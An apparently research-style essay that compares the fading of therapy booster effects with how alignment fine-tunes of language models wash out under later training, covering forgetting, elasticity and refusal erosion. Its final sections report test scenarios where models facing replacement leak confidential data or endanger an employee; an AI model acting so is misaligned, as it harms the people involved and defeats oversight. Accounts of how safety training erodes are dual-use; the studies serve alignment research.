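Booster sessions vary in content and number. A therapist might ask how the patient has been since the last visit, review the techniques that helped, and plan for a difficulty the patient expects, such as a new school or a bereavement. A treatment may include only one booster session or a planned series straight after the main course, which researchers call continuation-phase therapy.

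Therapists give several reasons for boosters, and these lead to different predictions about what happens after the last one.

Going over the techniques again in booster sessions should help patients remember and use them. If boosters work this way, the benefit should last for some time after the sessions end, because patients will have had more practice.

A therapist who sees the patient every month can also notice early signs of relapse, such as the patient avoiding crowds again or not sleeping. This protects the patient only while the sessions continue, unless the patient learns to spot the same signs alone.

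Contact with the therapist may also help in itself. A patient may feel less alone, or may keep up the exercises because the therapist will ask about them. This benefit should disappear when the contact ends, as abstinence often did when the payments ended.

Many treatments aim to maintain their effects without booster sessions by using the last few sessions of the main course to prepare patients for possible relapse. Patients consolidate what they have learned, list the warning signs and write a plan. This preparation is partly meant to stop them depending on the therapist, which is in tension with the idea that continued contact keeps people well.

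### Young people's treatments with and without boosters

The most favourable evidence for boosters comes from Gearing, Schwalbe and colleagues (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Booster Sessions in CBT Treatment*. They pooled 53 studies of CBT, covering 1,937 children and adolescents with anxiety or mood disorders, and compared the studies that included boosters with those that did not. They reported effects as correlations (*r*), from 0 for no effect to 1. Six months after treatment, the effect was 0.64 in studies with boosters and 0.48 in studies without. They concluded that boosters make CBT more effective and its effects longer lasting.

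Sun, Rith-Najarian and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment Features Associated with Youth Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Follow-Up Effects*, studied a larger set of treatments and reached a different conclusion. They examined 106 versions of CBT for young people, tested in 76 randomised trials. They counted a treatment as having boosters only if at least one session took place after the main course ended, so leaflets and unused optional sessions did not count. Twenty-two of the treatments had boosters.

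To compare the two analyses, the correlations can be turned into effect sizes with a standard approximation:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

All of these are pre–post effects, so they include whatever improvement would have happened anyway.

| Analysis | When tested | With boosters | Without boosters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearing and colleagues | End of treatment | 1.42 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Gearing and colleagues | Six months later | 1.67 | 1.09 | 0.58 |
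| Sun and colleagues | End of treatment | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Sun and colleagues | Follow-up | 1.61 | 1.17 | 0.44 |

In the raw results of both analyses, treatments with boosters did much better at follow-up than treatments without them, but the booster treatments were already about 0.4 ahead at the end of treatment, before the boosters began.

Booster sessions held after the end-of-treatment test cannot have improved scores on that test. Some studies may have tested late, after a booster or two, and children may have felt better knowing that more sessions were coming, but neither is likely to explain a gap of 0.4. More probably, the treatments with boosters were better or more generous in other ways, or their patients had more severe symptoms and so more room to improve. This is called confounding, and it means that the effects of these other differences can be mistaken for an effect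 of the boosters.

The useful figure is how much the gap grew after treatment ended. In the studies that Gearing and colleagues pooled, it grew by 0.17, which could be a real benefit. But only 30 of the 53 studies had a six-month follow-up, so the two rows describe different sets of studies. When the researchers adjusted for the patients' ages, diagnoses and type of treatment, the advantage of studies with boosters was 0.13 at the end of treatment and 0.08 at follow-up, in units of *r*. The adjusted advantage therefore shrank over the months in which the boosters were supposed to be working. (The smaller figure is the statistically significant one, which may be why the result looks more favourable to boosters than it is.)

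In the other analysis the gap grew by only 0.05. Proportionally, effects grew slightly more after therapy ended for treatments without boosters (24 per cent) than for those with them (21 per cent).

Sun and colleagues then adjusted for the disorder, the patients' ages, the other features of each treatment and how each trial measured its results. The advantage of boosters at follow-up fell from 0.44 to 0.06. The standard error was about 0.18, so the plausible range runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.42, which includes both no effect and a clinically worthwhile benefit.

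Sun and colleagues probably could not have reached a firmer answer with these data. Besides boosters, they looked at involving parents, setting goals, and preparing for relapse. Only one of the 106 treatments used boosters without any of these other features, so statistical adjustment could do little to separate the effect of boosters from the effects of the others.

Involving parents was the only feature that made a significant difference. It is an appealing approach because parents are still there after therapy ends. They can praise a child for facing a fear and withhold rewards for avoiding it, which is an informal kind of contingency management. After adjustment, treatments that involved parents were ahead by 0.40 at the end of therapy and by 0.31 at follow-up. Because the advantage was already there when therapy ended and did not grow afterwards, involving parents seems to make the treatment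 work better, with no sign that it makes the effects last longer. Sun and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of more durable effects, but that interpretation is open to the same objection as the booster result.

Boosters also had little average loss to prevent. Across all 106 treatments, the pre–post effect rose from 1.05 at the end of therapy to 1.29 at follow-up. Drop-out may explain some of that rise, since 20 to 40 per cent of families typically leave before a follow-up. If the rise is real, boosters could help only the minority of children who would otherwise get worse, and that benefit would barely change the average across all the children.

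### Trials that randomly assigned the extra sessions

Confounding is much less of a problem when patients are randomly assigned to extra sessions. Robin Jarrett, a psychologist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, led two such trials in adults with recurrent depression, published in 2001 and 2013.

Both studies first gave everyone about 12 weeks of cognitive therapy. Patients who responded then entered an eight-month continuation phase, in which some had ten more sessions of about an hour each. *Does Symptom Linkage Density Predict Outcomes in Cognitive Therapy for Recurrent Depression?* reports that these took place twice a month for two months and then monthly for six.

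In the 2001 trial, the comparison patients had no further therapy but came in for assessments on the same schedule. If the extra sessions had helped only because someone was checking on the patient, the assessments should have helped about as much.

The extra sessions reduced relapse, and *Assessing the preventive effects of cognitive therapy following relief of depression* shows how the benefit changed over two years. It covers 79 patients, apparently most of those in the 2001 trial. Thirty-nine had the ten extra sessions and 40 did not. For each week, the researchers calculated the share of each group that was in a depressive episode.

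| Weeks after the main course | Risk with extra sessions, as a share of the risk without |
|---|---|
| 1 to 35 (the extra phase) | 18% |
| 1 to 74 | 43% |
| 75 to 101 | 54% |

The middle row includes the weeks in the row above it, which hides how much the benefit dropped when the sessions stopped. If the comparison patients' risk was about the same every week, the treated patients' risk in weeks 36 to 74 must have been about 65 per cent of theirs:

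(35 × 18% + 39 × 65%) / 74 ≈ 43%

So the reduction was about four fifths during the extra phase, about a third after it, and then a little under a half. This rough calculation suggests that much of the benefit was lost when the sessions ended, but a fair part of it remained.

The researchers also found that symptoms spiked temporarily in both groups when treatment stopped. The spike came at the end of the main course for the comparison patients, and eight months later for the patients who had extra sessions. This makes the 18 per cent look better than it should, because for some of that time the comparison group was going through its spike while the other group was still in therapy. The extra sessions were, in part, postponing the spike. Nobody knows what causes it. Patients may become anxious about managing alone, or therapy may have been suppressing symptoms that never went away.

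These figures are uncertain because they come from 79 patients at a single clinic, some of whom also had other treatment. The 2013 trial was larger and used a harder test. In *Preventing depressive relapse and recurrence in higher-risk cognitive therapy responders*, Jarrett, Minhajuddin and colleagues started with 523 patients and selected the responders most likely to relapse, those whose symptoms had not stayed consistently low towards the end of the main course. They randomly assigned 86 to the extra sessions, 86 to the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) and 69 to a placebo pill. All three treatments stopped after eight months, and the researchers followed patients for another two years.

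Fluoxetine is a good comparison because antidepressants are a clear case of support that works while it continues. *Psychological interventions to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression* (Krijnen-de Bruin, Scholten and colleagues, 2022) cites pooled analyses in which 16 to 18 per cent of recovered patients relapsed if they kept taking their medication, compared with 36 to 41 per cent if they stopped. If cognitive therapy teaches skills that patients keep, it should protect them better than a drug after both have ended, as Jarrett and colleagues predicted.

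During the eight months of treatment, the therapy and fluoxetine groups relapsed at almost the same rate, and both did significantly better than the placebo group. After treatment stopped, the therapy patients relapsed about as often as the fluoxetine patients. Psychiatric News (2013) quotes Jarrett's conclusion that "the preventive effects of both treatments dissipated".

Average symptoms followed the same course. Vittengl, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Stable remission and recovery after acute-phase cognitive therapy*, studied the same 241 patients. During the extra phase, symptoms were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the therapy group than in the placebo group, and 0.25 lower in the fluoxetine group. In the two years afterwards, symptoms did not differ between the three groups. The groups were also equally likely to reach recovery, defined as 35 consecutive weeks with few or no symptoms.

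The two trials may disagree less than they seem to. The 2013 trial included only higher-risk patients, whose remission was already unstable, and ten sessions may be too few to give them a lasting benefit. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that some of these patients need longer treatment. The lasting benefit in the smaller trial may also have been partly due to chance.

### Lower risk, delayed relapse, or neither

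"Dissipated" could mean that patients lost everything they had gained from the extra sessions, or only that they stopped gaining more. The difference is large, as an invented example shows. Of 100 patients who have boosters, 80 are still well when the boosters end. Of 100 who don't, 65 are. Over the next two years, 40 per cent of those 65 relapse, which leaves 39 well. What happens to the other group depends on what the boosters did:

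| Effect of the boosters | Share of the 80 who then relapse | Still well after two years | Lead over the 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the risk permanently | 25% | 60 | 21 |
| Lowered the risk only during the sessions | 40% | 48 | 9 |
| Delayed relapses that happened anyway | 51% | 39 | 0 |

If boosters permanently lower a patient's risk of relapse, the lead of 15 patients keeps growing after the last session. If they lower it only during the period of contact, both groups relapse at the same rate afterwards, and the lead shrinks to nine patients who would otherwise have relapsed. The whole lead disappears only if boosters just delay relapse, which would require patients who had them to relapse faster than the others once the sessions stop.

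The roughly equal relapse rates after treatment in the 2013 trial are therefore consistent with the sessions helping only while they continued, and are not evidence that the sessions were useless.

Even that reading assumes that the groups were still comparable after the extra phase, which they were not. Only 181 of the 241 patients entered the follow-up. The placebo group had more relapses in the first eight months, so it had probably already lost many of the patients most prone to relapse, while the therapy group still had them. The therapy could therefore have given some lasting protection even if relapse rates were equal from then on. Counting every relapse from the day of random assignment avoids this problem and shows whether the therapy group's lead grows or shrinks.

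Results counted that way are more encouraging. Krijnen-de Bruin and colleagues pooled randomised trials of psychological treatments meant to prevent relapse in people who had recovered from depression. Over periods of up to two years, patients who had such a treatment were 24 per cent less likely to relapse than those who had usual care (plausible range 14 to 32 per cent). If 54 in 100 patients would relapse within two years under usual care, about 41 would relapse with the treatment. The benefit seemed to persist beyond two years, but that estimate is less certain because it rests on only five comparisons. For anxiety, they found only two trials, too few to pool.

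An advantage at two years could be what remains of a larger one during treatment, so it also matters whether the advantage grew or shrank. *Reducing relapse and recurrence in unipolar depression* reports that, compared with assessment alone, continuation-phase therapy reduced relapse by 21 per cent at the end of the extra sessions and by 29 per cent at follow-up. A benefit confined to the sessions should have shrunk by follow-up, so the increase suggests a lasting change in risk. However, the two figures may come from different sets of studies, and the analysis predates the 2013 trial, which would have lowered the later figure.

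Preventive cognitive therapy, a course for people who have recovered from depression, is the best candidate for a lasting change. It is meant to change the beliefs that make them vulnerable to another episode. *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help for recurrent depression in the primary care setting* cites a trial in which, among patients with four or more earlier episodes, 75 per cent of those who took the course became depressed again within five and a half years, compared with 95 per cent of those who received usual care.

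Five times as many treated patients stayed well, 25 in 100 compared with 5 in 100 under usual care. A benefit that ended with the course could hardly explain this difference. If both groups had relapsed at the same rate after the course, the treated group would already have had five times as many well patients when it ended. This would have required at least four fifths of the usual-care group to relapse by then. Even in Jarrett's pilot study, it took two years for about three quarters of patients to relapse. The treated patients must therefore have had a lower risk of relapse for a long time after the course, unless the gap arose by chance, which is a real possibility when a result applies to only some of a trial's patients.

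Boosters that help only while they continue can still be worthwhile. Ten hours of therapy over eight months is a small commitment for someone who might otherwise have another depressive episode. But the sessions have to continue for as long as the risk does, like payment for abstinence or replay in model training, where developers keep mixing old examples into new material. To find out which patients need continued sessions, researchers could give everyone boosters for eight months and then randomly choose who stops, as the therapeutic-workplace trial did with its drug tests.

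## What withdrawing support means for a trained model, and what the human cases predict

A trained language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and these stay the same until someone trains the model again. The model therefore does not forget as time passes, whereas a child who leaves a preschool programme goes on learning and forgetting, and a patient whose vouchers have stopped can still buy cocaine. An alignment fine-tune can fade only if training continues, and how far it fades should depend on what the later training rewards.

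### Three kinds of later training

In the earlier example, a developer fine-tuned a model to admit when it does not know an answer. Later training can keep rewarding this behaviour, ignore it, or reward its opposite.

| Later training | Example | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Continued support | Computer code, with some of the honesty examples mixed in | Booster sessions, or a job that still requires clean drug tests |
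| Neutral training | Computer code alone | Ordinary school after a preschool programme |
| Opposing training | Examples that reward a confident guess | Cocaine's own reward after the vouchers stop |

The match for neutral training is the loosest, because an ordinary school goes on teaching everyone the skills that the preschool taught.

Continued support usually takes the form of replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on the open model Nemotron 3 Super. Its developers mixed their new material with part of the original post-training data and with fresh examples the unmodified model had written, because forgetting can weaken a language model's safety as well as its skills.

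It can be hard to tell whether training is neutral towards a behaviour. A large set of ordinary questions and answers may contain a few refusals, or many confident guesses, that nobody put there on purpose. One check is to give the same training to a copy of the model that never had the alignment fine-tune. If the copy then shows the behaviour less, the training opposes it, and if the copy doesn't change, the training is roughly neutral. The check fails if the copy didn't show the behaviour before this training, because the behaviour can't become any less frequent.

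### Why neutral training can erode a behaviour

Neural networks often get worse at an old task while they learn a new one, even if the tasks are unrelated. Researchers have called this catastrophic forgetting since about 1989. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks, so an update that helps with one can disturb another.

A simple example is an invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that outputs *ax* + *by* for an input (*x*, *y*). Both weights start at zero. Alignment training raises *a* to 40 and *b* to 20, which gives the wanted output for the input (2, 1), since 2 × 40 + 20 = 100. The next task requires an output of 0 for the input (1, 2), but the model now outputs 40 + 2 × 20 = 80.

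Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed models of this kind. Training on the new task alone moves the weights to the nearest values that fit it:

new weights = old weights + (target − output) / (*x*² + *y*²) × (*x*, *y*)

Here (0 − 80) / 5 is −16, so *a* changes by −16 and *b* by −32.

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Output on the wanted behaviour | Output on the new task |
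|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After alignment training | 40 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| After the new task | 24 | −12 | 36 | 0 |

The behaviour has dropped from 100 to 36, though nothing in the new task penalised it. Weights of 66⅔ and −33⅓ would have fully preserved the behaviour and performed the new task perfectly. Training did not reach them because it no longer included any examples of the behaviour.

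An untreated copy already gives 0 on the new task, so it would not change, and the retention ratio is 36 per cent. If the target on the new task had been 50 instead, the treated model would have ended on 76 and the copy would have risen to 40, leaving the same gap of 36.

How much the model loses depends on how the two inputs overlap. If the new input had been (1, −2), which is at right angles to (2, 1), the model would have kept all of the behaviour. Evron and colleagues show that when one set of weights can do both tasks, a model that learns each task once forgets nothing if the tasks are at right angles or coincide, and forgets the most if they partly overlap. Training on the old task again also reduces the loss. In the example, the behaviour is at 59 after a second round of both tasks and at 74 after a third.

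Developers who fine-tune a safe model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, often find that it refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards. This is surprising because a language model has so many weights that the changes needed for unrelated tasks should be almost at right angles, and so cause little forgetting. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a few directions in which small changes to the weights do a lot of damage. The first updates for a new task may avoid those directions, but later updates can bend towards them. Under the conditions of their proof, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least as the square of training time, and the damage grows as the square of that distance. Early damage would then grow with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply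 it by 16.

The proof covers only the early part of training, and only models that meet its conditions. Springer and colleagues tested on two small models whether safety is concentrated in a few directions and whether overlap with those directions predicts harm, but they did not test the fourth-power curve. The overlap measure worked fairly well when training could change every weight, but not with a popular method that restricts the changes to save computing resources.

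A behaviour that disappears may also still be stored in the model's weights. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model facts about invented people, then trained it only on new people. In one version of the experiment, the model's recall of some old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the same training continued, and then slowly declined. The early updates had shifted the model's internal states for all the old facts in the same direction, which hid the facts without erasing them. Later updates reversed much of that shift, but smaller changes specific to each fact built up and did lasting damage. A single test after training cannot show whether a fact is hidden or erased.

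Conduct may not work like factual recall, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a similar pattern for safety. Harmless fine-tuning left the model's internal representation of safety intact but disrupted the later step that turns it into a refusal.

### The elasticity claim

So far, the new task has disturbed the old behaviour only as a side effect. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that later training moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour in particular, because pretraining used far more data than alignment did. They call this elasticity.

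Their argument treats training as compression. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, so the size of the compressed text measures how well the model fits it. Suppose a model has learned from a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set, and someone adds a third set that is smaller still. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the fit to each of the first two sets then worsens in inverse proportion to its size:

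size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for both datasets

"Language Models Resist Alignment" compares the effects of pretraining and alignment to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If pretraining used 100,000 times as much data as alignment, further training should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

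The theorem's weakness is that it describes a model fitted to all three datasets as one mixture, with each weighted by its size. Developers train models in successive stages, and a later stage can change a model a great deal with very little data. In the two-weight example, once the model had learned the first task, further repetitions of it would make no difference. The proof also assumes that probabilities in all three datasets follow the same heavy-tailed pattern, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

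They tested the claim in two ways. First, they split a fine-tuning dataset into three parts and saved a version of the model after training on each part. They then trained later versions to imitate earlier ones, and earlier versions to imitate later ones. Imitating an earlier version was easier in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although the closest result was a training loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721. This is weak evidence that fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pretrained state, because every version had already been fine-tuned, and a less-trained version's answers may be easier to imitate.

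In the other test, they looked for what they call rebound. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers did better at first, but then declined faster and ended up worse. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

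But negative reviews and unsafe answers oppose the earlier training, so a model trained on them should become more negative or less safe whether or not anything pulls it towards pretraining. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so their faster reversal may only reflect faster learning. Ji and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and saw the same pattern. The pattern is therefore unlikely to arise just because negative text is easier to learn, but the second round of training still opposed the first.

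The theorem covers any small later dataset, so neutral training should also cause reversion. Training on neutral data would therefore be the fairer test. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports one such test, in which models pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI showed no sign of elasticity.

### Rebound and driving forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, try to separate what the new data does from what the model's existing behaviour contributes. In the simplest case, where each answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word) and training on one answer does not affect similar ones, their formula is

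change in *S* = *η* × *S*(1 − *S*) × [*D* − *S* × *N*₊ + (1 − *S*) × *N*₋]

*S* is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *D* is the driving force. It is positive if the new data resembles the model's aligned answers more than its other answers, negative if the reverse, and near zero for neutral training. The last two terms together are the rebound force. *N*₊ measures how narrow the aligned answers are by summing the squares of their probabilities. It is 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if the model has ten equally likely refusals. *N*₋ does the same for the non-aligned answers.

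Suppose that 80 per cent of a model's answers are aligned, that its non-aligned answers take ten equally likely forms, and that the driving force is zero. If every aligned answer is the same stock refusal, the rebound force is −0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1, or −0.78. If the aligned answers are split evenly among ten refusals, it is −0.06. The formula predicts that the single stock refusal will erode 13 times as fast as the ten varied ones.

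The formula does not include the pretrained state, although the word "rebound" suggests a return to it. If the aligned and non-aligned answers are equally varied, the rebound force pulls the model towards 50 per cent, whatever it did before the fine-tune. The two forces are also not really separate. When the training data consists of the model's own typical answers, they cancel exactly and nothing changes on average, which is one reason to expect that replaying a model's own outputs will change it little.

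Huang and colleagues tested the role of narrowness by training models to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence, with ten stock sentences, with ordinary written refusals, or with refusals in ten different styles. They then trained the models either on unsafe answers or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The models started out equally safe, but those with narrower refusals lost their safety faster in both cases.

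The Alpaca result is more interesting because Alpaca is close to neutral. But the models had also been trained on Alpaca just before they learned to refuse, so the later stage may have returned them to recently learned behavior. That is a more specific process than unrelated training wearing away the refusals.

Huang and colleagues also found that safety training still affects a model after it has been reversed. They gave models safety training of various lengths, reversed it by training on unsafe answers until the safety score returned to its starting level, and then repeated the safety training. Models with longer initial training relearned faster. In one run, the typical probability the model gave to a token in the safety examples was about 35 per cent after the reversal, compared with 25 per cent before any safety training. Some of that increase could come from the reversal stage, which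 used similar questions, but the increase was larger after longer safety training. All of this is indirect evidence for the theory, because nobody can yet measure the two forces in a full-sized model.

### Edited behaviours that come back

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, changed models' behaviour without training, so they could check afterwards whether the original change was still there. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with refusing, and edited the weights to remove or weaken it. In five models, the average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 per cent. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning it rose to 61 per cent, and 69 per cent of the edit's effect had gone. After reinforcement learning with a different dataset, only 2 per cent of the effect had gone.

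The edit barely changed. Across all the experiments, later training restored on average 0.4 per cent of what the edit had removed, even where the models had largely gone back to refusing. The models must have recovered the behaviour through some other mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify. Checking that an alignment change is still in the weights therefore cannot replace testing what the model does.

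About 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning data consisted of refusals, which opposed the edit, so this may not be elasticity. A second edit, which made answers shorter, met less opposition from the data and kept 73 per cent of its effect on average under supervised fine-tuning. Results varied widely, though, and in one model the answers returned fully to their original length. The results suggest that even a little opposing data can have a large effect, but the study did not vary the number of refusals while keeping everything else the same, which a firmer conclusion would require.

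### Five predictions from the human cases

We can use the human cases to make predictions about a short alignment fine-tune. Each prediction compares the fine-tuned model with an untreated copy that receives the same later training.

In the pooled early-education studies, the average effect shrank by a similar share in each period. If alignment fades in the same way, each equal amount of neutral training should remove the same share of what is left, so the largest loss should come first. This prediction is wrong if nothing fades, or if the loss starts near zero and accelerates, as Springer and colleagues expect.

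In the preschool mathematics trials, early setbacks shrank towards zero just as early gains did, which suggests that bad effects should fade too. If so, neutral training should undo a small amount of dishonesty training about as quickly as it undoes the same amount of honesty training. Ji and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both saw reversals in either direction, but they used opposing data rather than neutral data. If neutral training removed the honesty and left the dishonesty, the prediction would be wrong, and developers would have a more serious problem than fadeout.

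In the therapeutic workplace, an extra year of paid abstinence had no apparent lasting effect, so a longer fine-tune should give no extra protection against opposing training. Huang and colleagues found something similar in models, which returned quickly to their starting level however long the first stage had lasted. The prediction would be wrong if tripling the length of the fine-tune left clearly more of the behaviour after the same opposing training.

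The human case relevant to replay is the 2013 trial of extra therapy sessions after depression, in which the benefit seemed to stop growing when the sessions ended. If replay works the same way, it should protect a behaviour only while it continues, and the behaviour should then erode as fast as in a model that never had replay. The two-weight example instead suggests slower erosion after replay, because each return to the old task left the weights closer to values that suit both tasks.

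Boston's preschools had no detectable effect on school test scores, but children who attended were more likely to start college on time. By analogy, a treated model whose behaviour has returned to the level of its untreated copy should still differ from that copy in some way, most likely by relearning the behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues found a trace that fits this prediction, but they found it after opposing training. The prediction fails for neutral training if, afterward, the two models relearn the behaviour at the same speed and assign the same probability to the original alignment examples.

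### Where the analogy fails

Most fadeout in schools comes from untreated children catching up, but an untreated copy of a model can catch up only if later training happens to teach it the behaviour. Retention ratios from school trials are therefore a poor guide to how much of a fine-tune will survive. This most weakens the prediction of a steady proportional decline, because the decline in the school data may largely reflect how fast the untreated children learn.

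An exact copy also allows a cleaner comparison than any school trial, provided that the copy gets the later training too. To measure how much of each edit survived, Glass and colleagues compared the edited models with the originals as they were before any later training. On that measure, the edit for shorter answers kept 103 per cent of its effect under reinforcement learning. But the same training also shortened unedited models' answers, from 108 tokens to 96 on average. Measured against those models, the edit kept 77 per cent. For refusals after supervised fine-tuning, the same correction raises the figure from 31 to 39 per cent.

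A developer usually chooses every later stage of a model's training, whereas a preschool does not choose what happens to the children over the next ten years, and a clinic cannot remove cocaine from a patient's neighbourhood. The developer can replay earlier training data during later stages, move the alignment fine-tune to the end, or run it again if tests show that the behaviour has faded. For a model that stays with its developer, fadeout therefore often results from the order of training and is fairly easy to fix.

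That control ends when a developer publishes the weights and other people train the model for their own purposes. It is also incomplete before then, because a developer can choose a dataset without knowing everything in it. In the study by Glass and colleagues, the refusals made up only about one example in a thousand.

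## An alignment fine-tune followed by unrelated training

The predictions above concern a short alignment fine-tune followed by unrelated training. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They took two models that other researchers had trained to behave better, trained both further on ordinary questions and answers, and measured how much of the improvement was left. They call the loss "wash-out".

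### The two starting models

Both models are versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and come from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). A model specification, or spec, is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. Developers usually teach it by fine-tuning on example conversations, but the same examples can fit several lessons. Li and colleagues therefore add a midtraining stage before the fine-tune, which trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

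A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might be learning to favour affordable things, American things, or only cream cheese. Li and colleagues midtrained one model on documents that attributed this preference to affordability and another on documents that attributed it to attachment to America, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese preferences. The affordability model then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the America model took more pro-American positions on politics.

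The spec in the wash-out test describes how an AI should regard its own replacement. It explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model should distrust its own arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas of impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The alignment fine-tune used 9,963 short conversations in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus applied this outlook to a range of questions. Two models received the fine-tune, one with no midtraining and the other after midtraining on documents about the spec.

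De la Fuente and Conmy measured misconduct in scenarios quite unlike those conversations. The model works as an email agent in an invented company and finds out from the messages that it may soon be replaced. It can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data in one scenario and by putting an employee's life at risk in the other. The researchers ran each scenario 300 times and averaged the results of the two.

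Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, also tested the released models, so three sets of measurements exist:

| Misconduct rate measured by | Original model | Fine-tune only | Midtraining, then fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% |
| De la Fuente and Conmy | 40–46% | 12% | 4% |

These rates depend on how researchers measure them. De la Fuente and Conmy found that one AI grader flagged the life-threatening acts about twice as often as it should have, and that an 8-point gap between two models disappeared when they tested both in the same session. But all three teams found that the fine-tune removed most of the misconduct and that midtraining removed a little more.

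### What the unrelated training did

Before any later training, the alignment fine-tune lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, from about 70 per cent to 46. Part of the drop came from fine-tuned models that kept reasoning and never gave a final answer. De la Fuente and Conmy therefore chose later training material that should restore the lost abilities. It consisted of general instructions unrelated to the spec, with reasoning and answers that Qwen3-32B itself had written. Both models trained on the same examples.

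Science accuracy recovered as the training went on, but misconduct rose back towards its original level. At the worst point, the model with only the fine-tune retained 12 per cent of the change that alignment training had produced, and the midtrained model retained 61 per cent.

Suppose the original model misbehaves in 45 per cent of runs and a fine-tune cuts this to 10 per cent. If only 12 per cent of that reduction survives the unrelated training, the rate rises to about 41 per cent. A midtrained model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs before the unrelated training, and keeps 61 per cent of its improvement over the original model, ends up at about 21 per cent.

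De la Fuente and Conmy compared each model with the unmodified original, not with a copy of the original given the same later training. Using such a copy would probably change the results only slightly, because the training examples are the original model's own answers, and Huang and colleagues' formula implies that training the original on them would hardly change it.

But for the same reason, the later training may not be quite neutral, even though it would leave an untreated copy unchanged and so pass the check described in the previous section. A fine-tuned model that trains on these answers learns to imitate the model it was before the fine-tune. That could bring back its old habits even in situations the examples never mention. The recovery in science and the return of misconduct might then both result from the same change. Repeating the test with general answers from a different model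 would help to settle this. If the fine-tuned behaviour faded just as much, a return to the model's old habits could not be the main reason.

### How far to trust the two figures

With 300 runs of each scenario, a misconduct rate near 40 per cent is accurate to within about 4 points. That is roughly an eighth of the improvement, so noise in the tests cannot explain the gap between 88 and 39 per cent. However, picking the worst of several measurements exaggerates both losses somewhat.

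Chance in the training is a bigger worry. De la Fuente and Conmy trained each model further only once, with one random seed, which fixes details such as the order of the examples. They treat the result as strong evidence of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size. The model with only the fine-tune may also be unusual. It leaked data in 15 to 20 per cent of runs, but when they repeated the recipe, their copies leaked data in about 1 per cent of runs or fewer.

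The method of later training also affects how well the behaviour survives. Here, the later training updated the same adapter as the alignment fine-tune. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model and trained while the original weights stay fixed. In a separate comparison, the behaviour survived better when the later training used a new adapter, or changed all the weights at a lower learning rate. The 88 per cent may therefore be close to a worst case for this amount of training.

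The study also covers only supervised fine-tuning, while Anthropic has tested persistence through reinforcement learning. It covers only one unusual spec, measured with two scenarios, so a fine-tune for honesty or for refusing dangerous requests might fade faster or slower.

Wash-out itself probably isn't unique to this spec. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) lists earlier studies in which harmless fine-tuning weakened safety in several families of models, sometimes with only a small dataset. Bad behaviours that researchers have trained into models to test detection methods also fade under unrelated training.

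The difference between the two models is more surprising than the fading. In the pooled school trials, once researchers knew a programme's effect at the end, hardly anything else about the programme helped predict its later effect. These two models had similar effects at the end of alignment training, yet the midtrained one kept about five times as large a share of its effect. Midtraining is the obvious explanation, but there are others. The midtrained model had more training on the spec in total. It also started with a higher science score (57 per cent against 46), so the later training had less to correct and may have changed it less.

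### General examples mixed in, or added afterwards

General examples do not always erode the behaviour. In a further experiment, De la Fuente and Conmy used replay: they shuffled 2,956 general examples (about 23 per cent of the mixture) in with the 9,963 alignment examples, so that the model trained on both kinds from the start. They compared this model with one trained on the same general examples only after its alignment training.

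| Training | Science accuracy | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 40–46% |
| Alignment examples only | 48% | 2–3% |
| General examples mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
| General examples added afterwards | 71% | Near the original rate |

Mixing kept nearly all of both the ability and the behaviour. This result is more reliable than the wash-out figures because it is an average over three training runs. The last row is less certain, because De la Fuente and Conmy give the rate in the life-threatening scenario as 48 per cent in one place and 35 in another, and that model came from an earlier series of runs. Both figures are well above the 5 per cent measured with mixing, so the direction of the difference is clear.

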